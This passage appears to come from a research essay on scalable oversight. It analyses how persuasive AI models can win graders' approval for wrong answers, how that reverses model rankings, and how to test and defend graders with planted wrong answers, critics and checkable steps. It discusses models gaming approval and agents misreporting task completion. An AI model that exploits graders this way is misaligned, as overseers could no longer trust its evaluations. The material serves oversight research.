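The persuasive model scores six points higher although it makes a third more mistakes. A bigger test would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking. With 1,000 answers from each model, six points is about three standard errors.

To see when this happens in general, let the plain model be right with probability p and the persuasive model with the lower probability q. Graders accept a share A of right answers, F of the plain model's wrong answers and G of the persuasive model's. The persuasive model ranks first when

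qA + (1 − q)G > pA + (1 − p)F

Subtracting F from both sides and rearranging gives

G − F > (p − q) ÷ (1 − q) × (A − F)

The fraction in the middle is the number of extra mistakes the persuasive model makes, divided by its total mistakes. Here it is 10 ÷ 40, or a quarter. The term A − F measures how well the grader separates right answers from ordinary wrong ones, here 60 points. The two models tie when persuasion raises the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter of 60, or 15 points, so any G above 45% reverses the ranking. If G is 60%, the persuasive model could be right only 40% of the time and still tie.

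Rankings reverse most easily between models of similar accuracy, which are also the ones developers most need a test to tell apart. A model that is right 94% of the time would outscore one that is right 95% of the time once graders accepted more than 40% of its mistakes.

The calculation assumes that graders accept both models' right answers equally often. If persuasive writing also helps right answers, a smaller advantage on wrong answers is enough to reverse the ranking, and if graders distrust the style, a larger one is needed. Something close to a reversal happened when Wen and colleagues trained models on approval, which rose by 6 to 14 points with almost no gain in correctness.

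### The best of several attempts

A grader's false acceptance rate also depends on how many tries the author gets. If one attempt at defending a wrong answer fools a grader 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts will fool the grader is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

That figure is a maximum because it assumes that every attempt has the same 30% chance, that the attempts are independent, and that the author can tell which one will work. An author who has to pick a draft blindly has only a 30% chance. In training, a reward model that imitates the grader can pick the draft, but only as well as it predicts the grader's verdicts.

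Real attempts are less independent, because they concern the same question and often the same grader. Suppose that for half the wrong answers, the grader knows the truth and no argument will work. For the other half, each attempt has a 60% chance of succeeding. One attempt still succeeds 30% of the time, but the best of five succeeds only 49% of the time. Drafts from one model also tend to repeat the same argument, and a grader who rejects it once will probably reject it again.

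Repeated attempts don't always get a wrong answer past a grader, either. *QED* (2026) describes a system that writes proofs for open mathematical problems and has another model check them. With GPT-5.5 as the checker, the system produced 214 candidate proofs across 18 research projects, or about 12 per project. The checker accepted 17, and experts in each field upheld all of them. With a sample this small, the true share of accepted proofs that are wrong could still be as high as about 16%. The system was also trying to find correct proofs, so this is weak evidence about an author that gains by hiding a flaw.

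### From lay judges to expert graders

In the experiments described earlier, judges accepted between 40% and 70% of wrong answers. The low figure came from human consultants in 2023 and the high one from a model trained on approval. For the same people and questions, the worst-case rate is at least as high as the one measured, because someone could always find a more persuasive argument. That minimum doesn't carry over to professional graders, because experts may reject answers that lay judges accept.

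Experts could also be misled more often than in these figures, because they grade harder work, where errors are harder to see, and because most of the persuaders in these studies wrote from a single prompt and weren't trained against their judges. The short tasks also make it harder to compare these results with experts' work. An expert with a day to check a proof may catch errors that nobody could catch in three minutes, but may also have 100 other proofs to check.

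Direct evidence on experts is mixed. *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes university-level problems that asked models to prove false statements. Several models invented mathematical properties and "proved" the statements anyway, and the expert graders gave these proofs 0 or 0.25. But the graders' comments show that they knew the statements were false, which made the proofs much easier to reject.

Experienced people do worse when nobody tells them where to look. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to review code in which other contractors had deliberately planted bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per item, but they caught substantially fewer of the bugs than AI critics did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the brevity of the reviews, then to gaps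 in the reviewers' knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

Scientific reviewers miss fabrications that a short search would expose. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, analysed 100 AI-generated false citations in 53 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. The sample contains only accepted papers, so it can't show how many false citations reviewers caught. Many reviewers probably never looked up the references, so the study is better evidence of what experts check than of what they can detect.

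Experts also use shortcuts that persuasive models could exploit. According to *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026), experienced mathematicians form an impression of a proof from its "smell" before they check the steps. This has worked reasonably well because people who lack the right intuition tend to write proofs with surface problems. A model trained to win approval might learn to remove those problems without fixing the underlying error.

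### Testing a grader with planted wrong answers

Other people's results don't transfer, so a developer has to test its own graders. One way is to plant persuasive wrong answers among ordinary answers and count how many the graders accept.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI used an early version of this test to find out whether AI critics help people. Paid labelers summarised some aspect of a long passage, such as a story's setting, and also wrote a misleading summary that was clearly wrong but would take readers a long time to see through. It might contradict a detail buried in the text or leave out something important. The writer recorded the intended flaw, and other labelers, who hadn't seen the passage, then listed every fault they could find.

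Labelers working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, and those who also saw eight criticisms written by a model found it 45% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of about five points. Saunders and colleagues asked labelers to list faults rather than give verdicts, so the 73% miss rate for labelers working alone isn't a false acceptance rate. A labeler could miss the planted flaw and still rate the summary poorly for another reason.

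Planted wrong answers should be as hard to judge as the mistakes graders will actually meet. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend a wrong option on each of 198 difficult science questions. The judge, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, didn't know this and accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers. It accepted 9.1% when they also told Sonnet that the judge was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defence, but the difference could be due to chance.

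When Sonnet answered the same questions normally, the judge accepted 7 of its 47 genuine mistakes (14.9%) without Sonnet changing its answer. The likely reason, as in Kenton and colleagues' study, is that models make most of their genuine mistakes on hard questions. On a harder exam, the judge accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and 25% of its right ones. Test designers should therefore plant wrong answers on questions that models get wrong.

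*Can You Trick the Grader?* prompted a model to write maths solutions containing deliberate logical errors, as if a student believed them, with no hint that anything was wrong. McAleese and colleagues went further and asked their contractors to confirm that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three tries. They didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. A developer whose model will train against a grader should likewise generate several drafts of each wrong answer, which models can do easily, then keep the most convincing and report how many were generated.

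Someone also has to confirm that each planted answer is wrong and record why. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five such collections, covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, with the specific errors marked by experts. Researchers can then check whether a grader who rejects an answer has found its flaw. A grader who rejects it because of clumsy wording would pass a test that counted only verdicts, but would miss the same error once a model learned to write better.

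**Keeping graders blind.** Graders shouldn't know which answers the developer planted, and nobody should grade an answer they wrote. The planted answers should match the others in length and format. McAleese and colleagues trained models to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code, and small models struggled, which suggests that the bugs left few obvious traces. Planted answers should also be rare. Graders who discover that half the answers are planted will become stricter, and the test will then measure how people grade when they are more suspicious than usual.

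The test needs right and wrong answers, each with an ordinary explanation and a persuasive one. Comparing the two explanations shows how much persuasive presentation adds to false acceptance of wrong answers, and whether it also leads graders to accept more right answers. The table gives invented results for three graders. Discernment, d′, is calculated from the first and third columns.

| Grader | Right answers accepted | Ordinary wrong accepted | Persuasive wrong accepted | d′ against persuasion |
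|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily persuaded | 90% | 30% | 60% | 1.0 |
| Resistant | 90% | 30% | 33% | 1.7 |
| Strict | 55% | 10% | 15% | 1.2 |

Developers should want the resistant grader's result. The strict grader accepts a quarter as many persuasive wrong answers as the easily persuaded one, but mostly because it rejects more answers of every kind, including 45% of the right ones. Its discernment is only slightly better. With 100 planted answers, an acceptance rate of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points, so small tests can detect only large failures. A good result also applies only to the kinds of arguments that the test's writers thought of.

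Overall accuracy is a poor way to report such a test, because a judge who simply believes a mostly truthful model can score well. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes comparing the rewards a model gets for arguing for the true answer and for the false one. By a simple version of that measure, the easily persuaded grader gives 30 points more for arguing for the true answer, and the resistant grader gives 57 points more. A negative difference would mean that the grader rewards arguing for the false answer more.

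The mix of right and wrong answers matters for the same reason. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) includes a test set of 16 AI-written proofs of research-level mathematics, each refereed by two or three mathematicians. Only three are correct, so a grader who rejected every proof would be right 81% of the time. The test avoids this problem by scoring graders on whether they find the proofs' 24 known errors without inventing others.

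In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) made seven copies of one data-science project, planted a different error in each, and had seven models grade them. The original averaged 95%. The copy that generated random numbers and described them as downloaded earthquake data averaged 14%, because the grading scheme gives zero for simulated data and six of the seven models applied that rule. The seventh, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave that copy 100%.

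The other six errors hardly lowered the scores. A copy with a false headline result averaged 92%, and one whose paper described a correction that the analysis no longer made averaged 90%. This is partly because the marking scheme divides 108 points among 26 items, so a serious error that affects one item takes off only a few points. The graders missed or forgave these errors even though none came with a persuasive defence.

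*BadScientist* (2025) tested model reviewers on fabricated papers and found that they often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still recommended accepting it. A test should therefore record the grader's final verdict as well as its comments.

### What each defence costs

The simplest defence is to grade the answer without its explanation. Suppose graders who see only bare answers accept 75% of right ones and 30% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. In the ranking example, the plain model would then score 61.5% and the persuasive one 57%, so they would be ranked correctly. But graders would lose the honest explanations that help them recognise right answers. Their accuracy on the plain model's answers would fall from 84% to 73.5%, while on the persuasive model's it would rise only from 70% to 73%.

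Some tasks, such as proofs and reports, also have no bare answer to grade, because the reasoning is the product. When there is a final answer, a correct one can hide bad reasoning even from graders who see both. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash detected errors in the reasoning of maths solutions 93.5% of the time when the final answer was wrong and 83% when it was right. A grader who saw only the final answer would miss every reasoning error in the solutions that reached the right answer.

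A second defence requires the author to break its case into steps that the grader can check. Zhang and colleagues show mathematically that adding checks catches more false results but also rejects more true ones. In one of their examples, a person verifies a matrix multiplication with five quick randomised checks, each with about an even chance of exposing a false result. A true result passes each check only about 98% of the time, because the model may answer badly or the person may make a mistake. After five checks, a false result passes at most 3.3% of the time and a true one at least 91.1%. If the person instead multiplies the matrices by hand in one go, the figures are 6.2% and 93.8%. The error rates are assumptions, since no people took part.

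These guarantees require checks that have a known chance of exposing an error, however the author responds. Such checks are hard to design for most arguments. Even when a conference schedule has 50 requirements and one hidden conflict, checking one requirement at random misses the conflict 98% of the time. Catching it at least 95% of the time requires checking 48 of the 50.

Checkable steps help AI graders more in code than in prose. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) reports a checking procedure for AI graders of research-level mathematics. For proofs in ordinary language, it cut false acceptances by a factor of up to 2.5, but the graders also rejected more correct proofs and agreed with human evaluators no more often overall. For code, including proofs in Lean, a language that lets software verify each step, false acceptances fell by a factor of 1.5 to 3 and agreement with human evaluators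 rose from 54.2% to 63.3%. Verified code can still prove the wrong thing if the formal statement doesn't match the original claim, so someone has to check that it does.

An opposing critic can point out flaws that the author hides, as the second advisor did in the debate experiments. In Saunders and colleagues' study, critics raised detection of flaws planted in summaries from 27% to 45%. The share of reported flaws that the summary's writer considered valid hardly changed (73% without critics, 71% with them). Critics can also invent flaws, which may lead graders to reject right answers. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more imaginary ones. Contractors who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, but this requires a person in every review.

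A critic may also detect a flaw but fail to explain it. Saunders and colleagues compared their models' ability to recognise a flawed summary with their ability to describe the flaw, and found no clear sign that the gap was smaller in larger models. If critics can detect a strong author's errors but not explain them, they would help graders less than their own accuracy suggests.

A developer can sometimes ignore the argument and check the result directly. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation (2026)* compares an AI agent's claim that it finished a task with an independent re-grading of the result. Comparing the claim with the original score would be less reliable, since a mismatch could mean either that the agent lied or that the first grader made a mistake.

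However, many outcomes are slow, expensive or impossible to establish, and those that are easy to check may not cover what matters. Alexander's graders received a report on whether each project's code ran, but code that runs without errors can still contradict the paper's main claim. Simple checks can also miss the same errors that people miss. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, passing the two easiest tests correlated more strongly with human approval (0.59) than passing all the tests did (0.49).

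Verifying a random sample of accepted answers takes much less work than verifying all of them. In the ranking example, 12.5% of the answers that graders accept from the plain model are wrong (9 of every 72), compared with 31% from the persuasive model (24 of every 78). A developer who checked 100 accepted answers from each would expect to find about 13 errors from the plain model and 31 from the persuasive one, a large enough difference to show that the ranking should be rechecked.
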